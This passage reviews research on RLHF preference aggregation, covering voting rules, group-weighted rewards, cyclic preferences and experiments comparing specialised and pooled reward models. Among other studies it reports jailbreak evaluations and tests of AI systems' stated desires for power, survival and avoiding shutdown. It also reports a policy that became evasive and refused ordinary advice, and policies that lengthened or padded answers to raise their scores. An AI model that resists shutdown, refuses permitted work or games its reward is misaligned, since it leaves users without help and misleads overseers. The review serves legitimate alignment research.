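A majority prefers A to either rival, but B has the highest Borda score. If judges compare all pairs equally often, the fitted model puts B about 0.71 points above A and predicts that 67% of people prefer B to A, but only 49% do. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a starting model that produces A and B equally often, the ideal policy produces B about 1,200 times as often as A.

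This may not be a bad result. Nobody ranks B last, and 49 people rank A last, so B is a sensible compromise. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda count favours answers most people find acceptable. Critics reply that it rewards blandness, because an answer that some people love and others hate loses to one that nobody minds.

C's influence is harder to defend. C could be B with a clumsy ending. A beats B by 51 to 49 when judges compare only those two, so B leads only because it is also compared with a worse version of itself. Language models produce many versions of the same answer, and Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that adding near-duplicates can change a pooled model's scores for unrelated answers. The proposed remedy gives less weight to answers that have many close neighbours, but somebody then has to define which answers count as close.

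A routine cleaning step can also change the winner. Many developers replace the judges' split on each pair with the majority's choice before training. The model then ranks answers by how many others they beat by majority, which is another voting rule, Copeland's. A beats two answers and B only one, so A comes first.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count also gives judges a reason to lie. If the 51 supporters of A falsely claim to prefer C to B, the scores become 1.02 for A, 1.00 for C and 0.98 for B, so A wins.

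### Votes without intensity

Choices also leave out how much people care. Suppose A is worth 1 point more than B to each of 60 people, and B is worth 10 points more than A to each of 40 others. B is then 340 points ahead in total, but the votes are 60 to 40 for A, so a pooled model scores A higher. The votes would be the same if the 60 felt strongly and the 40 hardly cared.

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions assistant whose developer asks customers whether they want to read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers are well off and would rather read something else, so the trained assistant leaves out information that poorer students badly need. They prove that no method that learns only from such choices can always rank responses correctly by average benefit.

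Votes partly reflect how strongly people feel if those who hardly care choose less consistently. If everyone in the example followed the Bradley-Terry formula, the 60 would pick A only 73% of the time, and B would win with 56% of the votes. But under this formula, a lead of 100 points would produce almost the same votes as a lead of 10. Pooled training also ranks answers by average benefit when opinions vary in the same way about every answer. In the Pell Grant case they don't, because one answer matters enormously to a minority.

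Ratings preserve more information. A model fitted to ratings by least squares, like some of the multi-attribute models above, predicts the average rating, so strong feelings count in full. But people may use the scale differently, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to those with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Asking each person for two comparisons instead of one can also help. Halpern and colleagues say that, under certain assumptions, the pairs of choices show what kinds of judge there are and how common each is.

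A preference model can also represent disagreement instead of averaging over it. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one to give each answer a range of possible scores, which should be wide where judges disagree. They tested it on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, pooled without labels showing which were which. The table shows how often each model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a language model into giving harmful help.

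| Preference model | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, both pooled, judged by the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Judging an answer by the low end of its range halved the error on jailbreaks but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by 2 points. The researchers note that a developer could instead combine separate helpfulness and harmlessness models, but only if the records show which question each judge was answering. They didn't train a policy with any of these models.

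### The case for adding people up

The best-known argument for a weighted sum across people comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who published it in 1955. He assumed that each person ranks gambles by expected utility, and that society's ranking of gambles has the same form. He also assumed that if every person is indifferent between two gambles, society is too. It follows that society's utility is, up to a constant,

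$$U(y) = \sum_i w_i\, u_i(y)$$

where $u_i$ is person $i$'s utility. The reason is that all these expected utilities are linear in the probabilities. If society's expected utility depends only on the individual ones, and all of them are linear, it has to be a weighted sum.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Each person's utility has an arbitrary scale, so choosing the weights means deciding how one person's gain compares with another's. The theorem also doesn't justify adding Bradley-Terry scores, which don't measure how much anyone gains.

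The assumption about society can also be disputed. Suppose two patients both need the only dose of a medicine. Peter Diamond, another economist, objected in 1967 that tossing a coin seems fairer than giving the dose to one of them, even if the sum of expected utilities is the same. Halpern and colleagues give an example about equality, in which one answer is worth 2 to everyone and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. With equal weights, the two answers have the same sum, but anyone who cares about the worse-off group will prefer the first answer.

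The same mathematics would support a weighted sum of qualities, with helpfulness and harmlessness in place of two people, but the assumption is less plausible for qualities. Suppose half of one policy's answers are both helpful and harmless, and the other half are neither. Half of a second policy's answers are only helpful, and the other half are only harmless. Each quality is present half the time under both policies, so a weighted sum must rate them equally. A developer might reasonably prefer the first policy because it gives half the users a good answer.

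### Looking after the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, argue that a single score can't serve groups with different preferences. As with different kinds of judgement, each group's share of the pooled data acts as a hidden weight. If $\phi^*$ is the pooled model's parameters and $\phi_u^*$ the parameters that would suit group $u$, they prove that

$$\lVert \phi^* - \phi_u^* \rVert \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1 - s_u)}{4D}$$

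where $s_u$ is the group's share, $\epsilon$ measures how distinctive its preferences are, and $D$ limits the size of the features that the model reads. For equally distinctive groups, the guaranteed mismatch is nine times as large for a group with 10% of the data as for one with 90%.

In an experiment with film reviews, most simulated judges wanted positive text and didn't care about length, while a minority wanted short text and didn't care about tone. A policy trained on the pooled score wrote very positive text but ignored the preference for brevity. A review can be both positive and short, so the policy could have satisfied both groups. If the minority were a fifth of the judges and everyone chose consistently, 90% of the votes would favour the positive text and 60% the short one. Brevity would then still add about 0.4 points to the pooled score, compared with 2.2 for positivity.

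Their alternative is to learn a separate score for each group, without being told who belongs to which, and to train the policy for the group that it serves worst:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_u \; \mathbb{E}\big[r_u(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The proof gives this objective less support than it seems to. It measures how far a policy trained on the pooled score falls short of one tailored to a single group. If the groups want opposite things, any shared policy falls short by that measure, including one trained with the minimum. As with qualities, using the minimum also requires a common zero and scale, and a small group that is hard to please can determine most of the training.

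### What a preference model should satisfy

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should use social choice theory to decide who gives feedback, what kind they give, and how to combine it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that every preference-learning objective implicitly defines a collective decision rule, so developers who ignore the theory still use one.

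Such rules can be compared by the conditions a good one should meet. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) takes two from voting theory. Pareto optimality requires that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets the higher score. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if some ranking the model can express agrees with the majority on every pair, the model adopts that ranking. In the example with 51 and 49 people, the ranking A over B over C agrees with the majority on every pair. Pooled training produces a different ranking, so it fails the second condition. It passes the first because it puts B above C, as everyone does.

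A restricted model can get even unanimous preferences wrong. Ge and colleagues studied scores that are a linear function of fixed features, as in a preference model that adds one trainable layer to a frozen language model. They proved that Bradley-Terry training, and a wide class of similar methods, can score one answer below another even when everybody prefers the first. All comparisons share the same few parameters, so the fit may rank a unanimous pair wrongly to reduce the loss on many others. A linear version of Copeland's rule meets both conditions. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) follows this up and examines what is lost by imposing them.

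These proofs show that failures can occur, but not how often. A large network trained end to end is much more flexible than a linear layer, although Halpern and colleagues report that the failure extends to richer models. A specialised model built as a small layer on a shared frozen network is closer to the case in the proof.

### An assistant still has to answer

Critics of single scores must still say what the assistant should do, because it gives one answer to each prompt. A developer with ten group scores must combine them into one policy or tell the assistant whose preferences to follow. The developer could combine them by taking the minimum or using Borda count, for example.

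Halpern and colleagues list some ways to avoid giving everyone the same answer. The assistant can show several answers, write a statement that most groups could accept, follow the preferences a user has stated, or vary its answers in proportion to the groups' views. Showing several answers or writing a shared statement still requires choosing what to include. Following a user's preferences works well for tone or length, but some requests, such as one for help harassing a neighbour, affect other people too. Varying the answers lets minority views appear across many conversations, though a user may get an answer that suits somebody else.

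Some disagreements disappear once the assistant knows more. If a student mentions her family's income, the assistant needn't choose between what suits rich students and what suits poor ones when deciding whether to bring up Pell Grants. Either design can learn this if the information is in the prompt and the training data include similar cases. The disagreements that remain have to be settled by some rule, but that doesn't justify the particular rule that pooled training happens to apply.

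### Preferences that run in a circle

Sometimes no ranking agrees with the majority on every pair of answers. Suppose a third of people rank A over B over C, a third rank B over C over A, and a third rank C over A over B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No score can match all three majorities, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. Bradley-Terry training gives all three the same score and predicts an even split on every pair. A weighted sum of specialised scores has the same limitation, because it also gives each answer one number.

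Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, give each answer several numbers instead. They call their design the General Preference Model, where "general" means that it can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences, including cycles. In the simplest version, each answer gets two numbers, $v = (a, b)$, and the log-odds that people prefer answer $i$ to answer $j$ are

$$s(i \succ j) = a_i b_j - b_i a_j$$

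If $b$ is 1 for every answer, this is $a_i - a_j$, the Bradley-Terry model. But if the three answers are points on a circle of radius 1, spaced 120 degrees apart, each one beats the next with log-odds of 0.87, or a probability of 70%. Larger versions use several such pairs of numbers, and the prompt determines how much each pair counts.

The researchers tested this on four small sets of cyclic preferences, with 216 to 363 cases each. Their model got 100% of the comparisons right on every set, and a Bradley-Terry model got between 50.0% and 62.9%. Any single score gets at most two of the three pairs in a three-way cycle right, or 67%. The researchers compare the Bradley-Terry model to random guessing, but its best result is close to that limit. They also drew the test comparisons from the same datasets as the training comparisons, so the results show that their model can fit cycles, not that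 it can predict them for new prompts.

More importantly, they constructed the cycles themselves by taking answers with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and changing which quality they compared from pair to pair. A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on helpfulness, and C beat A on honesty. The ratings for each quality contain no cycles, so two specialised models could represent them all if the records showed which quality each comparison was about. The test therefore doesn't show how often people's overall preferences about a language model's answers form cycles.

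On RewardBench, the new model scored 82.3% and the Bradley-Terry model 74.9% with a 2-billion-parameter base model. With 8 billion parameters, they scored 91.9% and 90.6%. The new model's scores are the best from four sizes of its design, and the gains may not come from its ability to represent cyclic preferences. Zhang and colleagues also trained policies with both sizes of preference model and two algorithms, which gave four comparisons. In all four, after the third round of training, the new model's policies beat GPT-4-turbo's answers more often than the Bradley-Terry policies did. But they also wrote longer answers, and they did worse than the Bradley-Terry policies in all four comparisons once the evaluation corrected for length.

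A policy trained on cyclic preferences needs a target other than the highest score. Halpern and colleagues describe the maximal lottery, a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats on average in a majority vote. For the three-way cycle, it gives each answer a third of the time. If one answer beats every rival, the lottery always picks that answer. In the example with 51 and 49 people, it always picks A, so 49 people always get the answer they like least. If each person chooses according to a Bradley-Terry model, the lottery's worst-case loss of average benefit is nearly the smallest possible among methods that use only anonymous choices.

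### Weights for groups and for individuals

Several recent methods keep a separate score for each group and make the weights explicit. *APPA* adapts an earlier formula that combines the scores of $N$ groups with one adjustable number:

$$R = \frac{1}{\alpha} \log\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{g=1}^{N} e^{\alpha r_g}\Big)$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 0, this becomes the plain average, and as $\alpha$ becomes very negative, it approaches the minimum. If two groups score an answer 0.9 and 0.3, the average is 0.6, the minimum is 0.3, and $\alpha = -10$ gives 0.37. The developer can choose any compromise between the two rules, but has to choose $\alpha$ before training.

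Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026), in *APPA*, replaced this fixed number with a weight for each group that changes during training. Their method keeps a running average $h_g$ of how well the policy has served group $g$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and sets

$$\alpha_g = \frac{e^{(1-h_g)/T}}{\sum_{g'} e^{(1-h_{g'})/T}}, \qquad T = 0.1$$

For two groups with averages of 0.8 and 0.7, the weights are 0.27 and 0.73. The combined score uses these weights in a similar logarithmic formula, but switches to a plain average when the groups' scores are nearly equal. Each group scores the policy's answers on its own computers, so its preference records stay private.

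They trained three models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters to predict how groups answer survey questions. The groups were countries in one dataset and US demographic groups in the other. On the international questions, APPA had a higher average score and a higher worst-group score than either the average or the minimum, for all three models. It improved the worst-served group's score by up to 28% over plain averaging. The US results were less consistent. When the task was to predict the share of people who chose each option, the minimum had a higher average score than APPA with the smallest model (0.823 against 0.780). When the task was to rank the options, the minimum also did slightly better for the worst-served group with one model (0.294 against 0.285), though its average was lower.

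The test differs considerably from training an assistant, because the questions were multiple choice and the targets came from another model's predictions of each group's answers. A single prediction scored at least 0.81 for every country, so the countries may not have disagreed very much.

A formula sets the weights in *APPA*, but the researchers chose its constants. With $T = 1$ instead of 0.1, the same two groups would get weights of 0.48 and 0.52, so $T$ largely determines how much priority a badly served group gets. Somebody also has to decide which groups to count. Dividing people by country protects national minorities only if they have a group of their own. Because low scores raise a group's weight, a group could also gain influence by exaggerating its dissatisfaction, much as voters can under Borda count.

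Other methods try to preserve disagreement without naming groups. Halpern and three co-authors proposed one in 2025. It learns a small set of weighted scores that together match the observed split on each pair. If 60% of people prefer A to B, scores with about 60% of the total weight should rank A higher. These scores look like an ensemble, but the differences between them represent different views rather than errors.

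Some methods fit weights to each user. They learn a set of scores that all users share, then estimate each user's weights from a handful of choices. Wang, Mu and colleagues did this by adjusting the router of their gated experts. Letting users' choices set the weights seems right for tone, length or level of detail. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe. For qualities that affect other people, such as harmlessness, a developer or regulator still has to decide how far a user may lower the weight.

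## Experiments that compare the two designs

A policy trained on several specialised scores may beat one trained on a single overall score because of the design, or because it had more data, a larger network or better-tuned weights. To distinguish these explanations, an experiment must hold everything except the design fixed.

### What a fair test holds fixed

Labels are the hardest thing to match between the two designs. Suppose annotators make one overall choice on each pair of answers for the general model, and three narrow judgements on each pair for the specialised models. The specialised models then get three times as many judgements if both designs use the same number of pairs, but the general model gets three times as many pairs if both use the same number of judgements. It is probably best to give both designs equal annotation time, because developers pay for annotators' time.

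Model size raises a similar problem. If three specialised models have 7 billion parameters each, they have 21 billion in total, so a fair comparison could use a general model with 7 billion parameters or one with 21 billion. Gao and colleagues found that larger preference models lead to better policies, so this choice could determine the result. An experimenter with enough computing power can test both sizes.

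In a fair comparison, both designs also get the same number of tuning attempts. Suppose a developer tries 20 sets of weights that are equally good, and measures each on a separate test with a standard error of one point. The best result will beat the average by about 1.9 points through luck alone. A general model also has settings to tune, such as each domain's share of the training data, so it should get 20 attempts too.

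A comparison of the two designs needs a measure that neither was fitted to. A helpfulness model has an advantage on comparisons labelled for helpfulness, and a general model has an advantage on overall choices made by the annotators who supplied its training data. Having new judges compare answers from the policies trained with each design would be fairer. The policies should also be at a similar KL divergence from the starting model, because a score with a wider spread moves a policy further in the same number of steps.

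A weighted sum involves several decisions. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* separates the criteria, which determine what a judge checks, from the aggregation, which turns the verdicts into a score. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) also separates the weights from the aggregation. An experiment that changes all of these at once can't show which one mattered.

The control experiments in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* are a good example to follow because they change only the aggregation and keep the criteria and training algorithm the same. One alternative to the plain sum gives credit for a group of criteria only if the answer meets all of them. In the earlier rubric for removing red wine from wool, a short answer that named a cleaner but omitted the warning about hot water scored 3 out of 6. If the cleaner and the warning formed a group worth 5 points, the same answer would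 score 1 out of 6.

### Broad and specific principles

Anthropic's experiment with the "good for humanity" principle includes one tightly controlled comparison. Kundu and colleagues trained two preference models with 175 billion parameters on the same questions and the same pairs of answers. For the first, the AI judge chose between answers using four principles written for each of the five undesirable traits. For the second, it used nine broad principles, such as preferring the answer that is less risky for humanity in the long run. They also trained a third model using the broad principles and 97,706 more varied questions.

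The models took nine tests, most of them with 1,000 multiple-choice questions. Four tests covered stated desires for power, survival, self-replication and not being shut down. The others covered risk-seeking, discomfort with a lack of power, keeping options open, gaining more options, and insistence on a self-identity. A model got a question right if it scored the harmless answer above the risky one, so guessing would get about 50% right.

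The specific principles did slightly better on average, though the broad ones came very close on some tests. On self-identity, however, the models trained on broad principles preferred the harmless answer only about 60% of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait has a weaker connection to the good of humanity. That seems right, so the low score isn't clearly a mistake. Somebody who loves humanity could think it acceptable for an AI system to describe itself as having an identity. Only the specific principles settle that question in advance, so under the broad ones the judge has to decide.

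The two models trained on broad principles were better than the trait model at detecting ordinary harm. They beat it on 500 pairs of answers for which four crowdworkers had agreed on the less harmful one, and on 438 comparisons covering helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The one trained on more varied questions also beat a model trained on people's judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness at picking the less harmful answer. Larger trait models were better than smaller ones at recognising the traits but worse on the 500 pairs.

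These results depend on model size. The broad principles seemed to work only at 175 billion parameters, and the trait model also improved abruptly between 52 and 175 billion. Trait models did better when trained on pairs written by a 6.4-billion-parameter model than on pairs from models of 22 or 175 billion, possibly because the smaller model's answers were more varied.

However, the trait model was also a single network trained on pooled data, so the experiment compares broad principles with specific ones and provides little evidence on whether one preference model is better than a weighted sum of several. Testing that would have required training a separate model for each trait, fitting weights to the models' scores, and comparing the weighted sum with the pooled model.

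The policy experiment is further from such a test because none of its policies was trained on the trait model's scores. Kundu and colleagues trained three policies from the same starting point and on the same prompts, each with a different preference model. The first preference model was trained only on the broad principles. The second was also trained on 97,706 human comparisons of helpfulness. The third was trained on those comparisons and on AI judgements based on Anthropic's earlier, longer list of principles about harm.

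The policy trained without helpfulness data performed best after about 250 training steps and then became evasive. When a user asked what it would do to keep something essential to its survival, it said it wasn't designed to advise on such complex questions and recommended human experts. Crowdworkers found it less and less helpful. With helpfulness data, the policy was about as helpful as the one trained on the longer list and nearly as harmless.

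How harmless the evasive policy appeared depended on the measure. Crowdworkers were told to mark down the evasive answer when comparing two harmless ones, so the policy's harmlessness rating eventually fell. But on an automatic score that rated each conversation for harm from 0 to 4, it appeared the most harmless of the three, even though people liked it least.

Both policies trained on the broad principles also avoided taking positions. They answered "No" when asked whether they would make statements on either side of questions about politics, religion or ethics. In a longer answer about immigration, the policy trained with helpfulness data said that people should decide such issues. Some users would welcome that restraint, but it makes these tests a poor guide to how well the policies learned human values.

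### Marking errors or choosing the better answer

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) compared the two designs more closely in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. They trained a small language model, T5-large, to answer questions using passages supplied with each question. The same crowdworkers gave two kinds of feedback on its answers. In one task, they marked the parts of an answer that were irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent and those that were false or unverifiable, and noted missing information. In the other, they compared four answers to a question in pairs and chose the better answer overall in each pair. Each task took about six minutes per question and paid $1.65.

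The researchers trained three specialised models on the marked errors and one general model on the overall choices, all from the same base network. The relevance model scores each part of a sentence +1 or −1, and the factual model does the same for each whole sentence. The completeness model and the general model each give a single score at the end of the answer. The specialised models' weights are 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factual accuracy and 0.3 for completeness.

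Because two of the models score an answer in pieces and the completeness model scores it once, the relative influence of the three models depends on the answer's length as well as on the weights. A true, relevant sentence with no commas gets 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 points, and a false but relevant one gets 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. An answer with twice as many true, relevant sentences gets twice as many of these points but still only one completeness score. This could have encouraged padding, though in development tests the trained policy's answers were only about 5% longer than the starting policy's.

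Crowdworkers compared the finished policies' answers to 200 test questions. They preferred the policy trained on three scores in 30.5% of cases (61) and the one trained on the overall score in 24.5% (49), and called the rest a tie. If both policies were equally likely to be preferred, a split at least this uneven would occur nearly 30% of the time. With the same share of ties, it would take about 600 questions for a lead of six percentage points to be two standard errors above zero.

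The result for missing information is more convincing. The policy trained on three scores gave the more complete answer in 19.5% of cases and the less complete one in 9.5%, a difference that would rarely happen by chance. Its answers also contained fewer factual errors and less irrelevant material. The policy trained on the overall score made far fewer factual errors than the starting policy but produced more irrelevant or repetitive text. The specialised scores improved the qualities they measured, but their effect on overall preference is uncertain.

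Wu and colleagues also report that the completeness model predicted 70.9% of comparisons correctly and the general model only 57.2%. These figures come from different tasks. Deciding which of two answers leaves out more may be easier than deciding which is better overall, and annotators did agree more about specific errors than about overall choices. The low figure also means that the specialised scores were compared with a weak general model, which did not do much better than guessing.

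The larger problem is that the policy trained on specialised scores also received feedback more often. In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues used one toxicity detector to train GPT-2 in two ways. When the detector scored only the finished text, the average worst-case toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130. When it scored the change in toxicity after every sentence, the average fell to 0.081, and the text was also more fluent. Both versions used the same detector and trained for the same single quality, so the extra improvement came entirely from the timing of the scores.

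Some of the advantage in question answering may have the same cause. An experimenter could test this by giving the three specialised scores only at the end of each answer, or by training a general model to score every sentence. If the specialised scores still led to better results when both designs scored at the same points, the likely reason would be the division into qualities.

The experiment does show that the specialised scores had different effects. When the researchers removed the relevance model, answers became 76% longer and copied large amounts of text from the passages. When they removed the factual model, the policy tended to answer without using the passages, and it made up more facts. Even just lowering the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2 made the average answer 46% longer and raised the share of sentences that the factual model accepted from 76% to 86%.

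### One network for several preferences

Specialised scores can come from a single network. In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) trained assistants for users who differ in three ways. A user might want an answer that a schoolchild could follow or one that only a doctoral student could, a concise or thorough answer, and a friendly or unfriendly tone. GPT-4 compared pairs of answers on each of these six preferences.

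The researchers turned the comparisons into scores in two ways. They trained a separate preference model for each preference, and they trained one network that reads a description of a preference and scores how well an answer fits it. For a user who wants a simple, concise and friendly answer, the single network runs three times, once for each preference, and the policy's score is the average of the results.

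In a footnote, Jang and colleagues report that the single network worked better than several. They suspect that the scores of separately trained models were hard to put on a common scale. The footnote gives no numbers, so we can't tell how large the difference was.

The problem of scale is a plausible explanation, but so is shared learning, since the single network learned from the comparisons for all six preferences, whereas each separate model learned from only one set. Repeating the experiment with the separate models' scores standardised would help distinguish the two explanations.

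The single network produced three separate scores, not an overall judgement of which answer was better. The researchers combined these scores with equal weights, so the winning design was still a weighted sum of specialised scores. The footnote therefore supports sharing a network between scores, as Sparrow's rule model and ArmoRM also do, but not using a general preference model.

Jang and colleagues also trained a policy on overall judgements, for which GPT-4 chose the generally better answer. Excluding ties, the policy trained on three averaged scores beat it in about 60% of comparisons according to GPT-4 and 62% according to crowdworkers. But the winning policy also learned to follow a description of the user's preferences in its prompt. With such a description in its prompt and no further training, the starting model beat the policy trained on overall judgements 62% of the time according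 to GPT-4, though only 47% according to crowdworkers.

The evaluation also favoured the averaged scores. Judges compared the answers on each of the user's three preferences, and the researchers added up the verdicts with equal weights, which is almost how they had built the winning policy's training score. It would have been more neutral to let people choose the answer they preferred, using their own priorities among the three.

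### One pooled model or the right specialist

Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment*, come closest to a like-for-like test of how well the two designs predict preferences. They used five public datasets of human choices: Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, ratings of OpenAssistant conversations, answers from the web-browsing system WebGPT, and summaries. They sampled or repeated records so that each dataset supplied about 40,000 training comparisons, and trained one preference model on each dataset and one on all five.

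The next table shows each design's average accuracy on the five test sets. In the "right specialist" column, every comparison goes to the model trained on the matching dataset, which is what a perfect router would do. The next column uses a simple average of the five specialised models' scores.

| Parameters | Right specialist | Average of five scores | One pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | 65.5% | 54.9% | 62.6% |
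| 2.8 billion | 65.4% | 54.8% | 64.0% |
| 7 billion | 69.4% | 58.2% | 70.1% |
| 13 billion | 70.9% | 53.4% | 70.9% |

(These are averages of the accuracies that Zeng and colleagues list for each test set. Some of the averages printed in the paper don't match those accuracies. For the 13-billion-parameter specialists, for example, the paper prints 71.5%.)

Small pooled models scored 1.4 to 2.9 points lower than the right specialist, but the gap disappeared in the larger ones. The standard error of each average is about half a point, so the differences at 7 and 13 billion parameters could easily be chance. The shrinking gap agrees with Anthropic's earlier finding that larger preference models handle mixed data better.

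The setup favoured the specialists. Both designs used the same labels, but the five specialists together had five times as many parameters as the pooled model. They also had a perfect router, whereas a real one would sometimes send a prompt to the wrong model. The pooled model had to infer which standard applied.

Although the two designs tied overall at 13 billion parameters, the specialists did better on four of the five datasets, by 0.6 to 1.6 points, while the pooled model led by 4.9 points on WebGPT. WebGPT had the fewest original comparisons, about 17,000, so training on the other datasets as well could help most there. The WebGPT specialist's accuracy is listed as 67.07% at both 7 and 13 billion parameters, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. If the true figure at 13 billion is higher, the specialists were slightly ahead overall.

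The simple average of the five scores did badly, but it isn't a good test of a weighted sum. Each test set covered one kind of judgement, and the average added four scores that were irrelevant or opposed to it. Zeng and colleagues also found that the models' scores had different spreads. Fitted weights or a gating network would probably have done much better. Still, the result shows that averaging separately trained scores can lose most of what the models have learned.

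Zeng and colleagues found that the two designs differed in calibration error as well as accuracy. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is correct. If a model gives a probability of 80% to choices that are correct 70% of the time, the gap is 10 points. At 13 billion parameters, the error was 5.6 points for the pooled model and 2.8 for the right specialist. The pooled model ranked answers about as well, but the sizes of the differences between its scores were less reliable, and those sizes affect training under a KL penalty.

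To improve calibration, they kept a single pooled model but changed the weight of each dataset in every batch. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss on dataset $i$, measured only in the model's final layer, the weights are

$$\lambda = \arg\min_\lambda \Big\lVert \sum_{i=1}^{5} \lambda_i\, g_i \Big\rVert^2, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1$$

If two datasets have gradients of 3 and −1 in a single dimension, they get weights of 0.25 and 0.75, so the weighted gradients cancel. The dataset with the larger gradient therefore gets less weight, which is meant to favour preferences that the datasets share. This weighting cut the calibration error from 5.7 to 4.6 points at 7 billion parameters, but only from 5.6 to 5.0 at 13 billion.

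Zeng and colleagues then used the two kinds of pooled model to pick the best of four answers to each prompt, and trained policies to imitate the chosen answers. With the 7-billion-parameter preference models, GPT-4 preferred the policy from the reweighted model in 45% of comparisons and the other policy in 32%. The two preference models were almost equally accurate on helpfulness and harmlessness (72.3% and 72.4%), so they attribute the first policy's advantage to the reweighted model's better calibration.

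Better calibration can't be the direct cause, because picking the best of four answers depends only on the order of their scores, and a model can become better calibrated without changing that order. The two models must have ranked different answers first. Neither policy was trained with specialised models, so the experiment doesn't show whether the tie in accuracy would have led to equally good policies.

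### A checklist or one informed rating

With a rubric, researchers can change how they combine scores while keeping the criteria the same. *Rubrics as Rewards*, from the data company Scale AI, compares two ways of scoring answers to questions about medicine and science. In the first, an AI judge checks each criterion separately, and the score is a weighted sum. In the second, the judge reads the answer and the full list of criteria, each labelled by importance, and gives one overall rating from 1 to 10.

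A stronger language model wrote the criteria for each question, about 7.5 on average, after reading a reference answer. For example, recommending a safe dose might be "essential" and giving extra background "optional". For the weighted sum, the researchers set the weights by hand at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones, and 0.9 for avoiding common mistakes. The policy had 7 billion parameters, and both versions used the same judge and training algorithm.

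The single rating gave the best results overall. The researchers tested medical policies on HealthBench, which scores answers to 5,000 clinical conversations against criteria written by physicians, and science policies on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice questions. Because HealthBench uses a list of criteria, one might have expected it to favour the policy trained on a weighted sum. The researchers describe fixed weights as potentially brittle, though easier to control and interpret.

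But the single rating is still partly specialised, because the judge receives the separate criteria. When the judge gave an overall rating without them, the policy did much worse. The next table shows how policies trained on medical conversations scored on 1,000 HealthBench prompts kept out of training. In every row, the judge gives one overall rating.

| What the judge saw besides the question and answer | HealthBench score |
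|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| Criteria written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Criteria written by human experts | 34.8% |
| Criteria written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The criteria written from a reference answer raised the score by 12 points. Showing the judge the reference answer alone raised it by nearly 8 points, so much of the gain came from information the judge would otherwise have lacked. Turning the reference into criteria added another 4 points. A fair comparison of general and specialised judgement would give both judges the same information, which is roughly the case in the second and last rows.

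The choice of criteria mattered more than their weights. In another test on HealthBench, policies scored 34.9% when the rubrics contained only the essential criteria and 37.2% when they contained all of them. Removing the importance labels raised the score to 38.8%. Using the same four general criteria for every question also did worse than using criteria written for each question. If this holds elsewhere, developers may gain more from finding missing criteria than from fitting the weights of those they have.

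Criteria also helped some judges more than others. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score on a set of medical questions rose from 22.0% without a rubric to 26.7% with one. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, it barely changed, from 24.9% to 25.0%. With GPT-4o-mini, the usual judge, it rose from 25.3% to 27.9%. The benefit was largest for the smallest judge, but it didn't fall steadily with size, so we can't predict from four judges whether today's strongest models would still need the criteria.

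The weighted sum in this experiment was also simple. Its weights were set by hand, and each verdict was yes or no, so a criterion that the judge barely thought was met counted as much as one that was clearly met. Some methods instead use the judge's probability that the answer meets a criterion. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* points out that this often makes little difference, because confident judges give probabilities very close to 0 or 1. Its own method keeps the finer distinctions between answers to the same prompt and flattens only the scores outside that group's typical range. A weighted sum with fitted weights and graded verdicts might have come closer to the single rating, or beaten it.

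### The comparisons side by side

The experiments in earlier sections have similar gaps. ArmoRM learned from extra data, and ENCORE was tested only on safety. Compositional preference models outperformed the standard model only when that model had little data. The models in iterated training all judged the same overall preference.

The table lists what each comparison in this section held fixed and what changed besides the design. Only the second and last of the five rows report figures or rankings for policies trained with each design.

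| Comparison | Held fixed | What else differed | Which did better, and on what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kundu and colleagues: specific or broad principles | Questions, answers, AI judge, model size | Nothing, but both were single pooled models | Specific principles, slightly, on nine trait tests; broad principles on detecting harm |
| Wu and colleagues: three error scores or one overall score | Policy, base network, annotation time | How often the policy received a score | Three scores on completeness and errors; no clear winner on overall preference |
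| Jang and colleagues: one shared network or several | The set of preferences | How much data each network saw | One network, on an unstated measure; its separate scores were still averaged |
| Zeng and colleagues: one pooled model or the right specialist | Labels, base model | Specialists had five times the parameters and a perfect router | Specialists when small, a tie when larger, on accuracy; specialists on calibration |
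| *Rubrics as Rewards*: a weighted sum or one rating | Criteria, AI judge, policy, training algorithm | Number of judgements per answer | One rating made with the criteria in view, on HealthBench and GPQA-Diamond |
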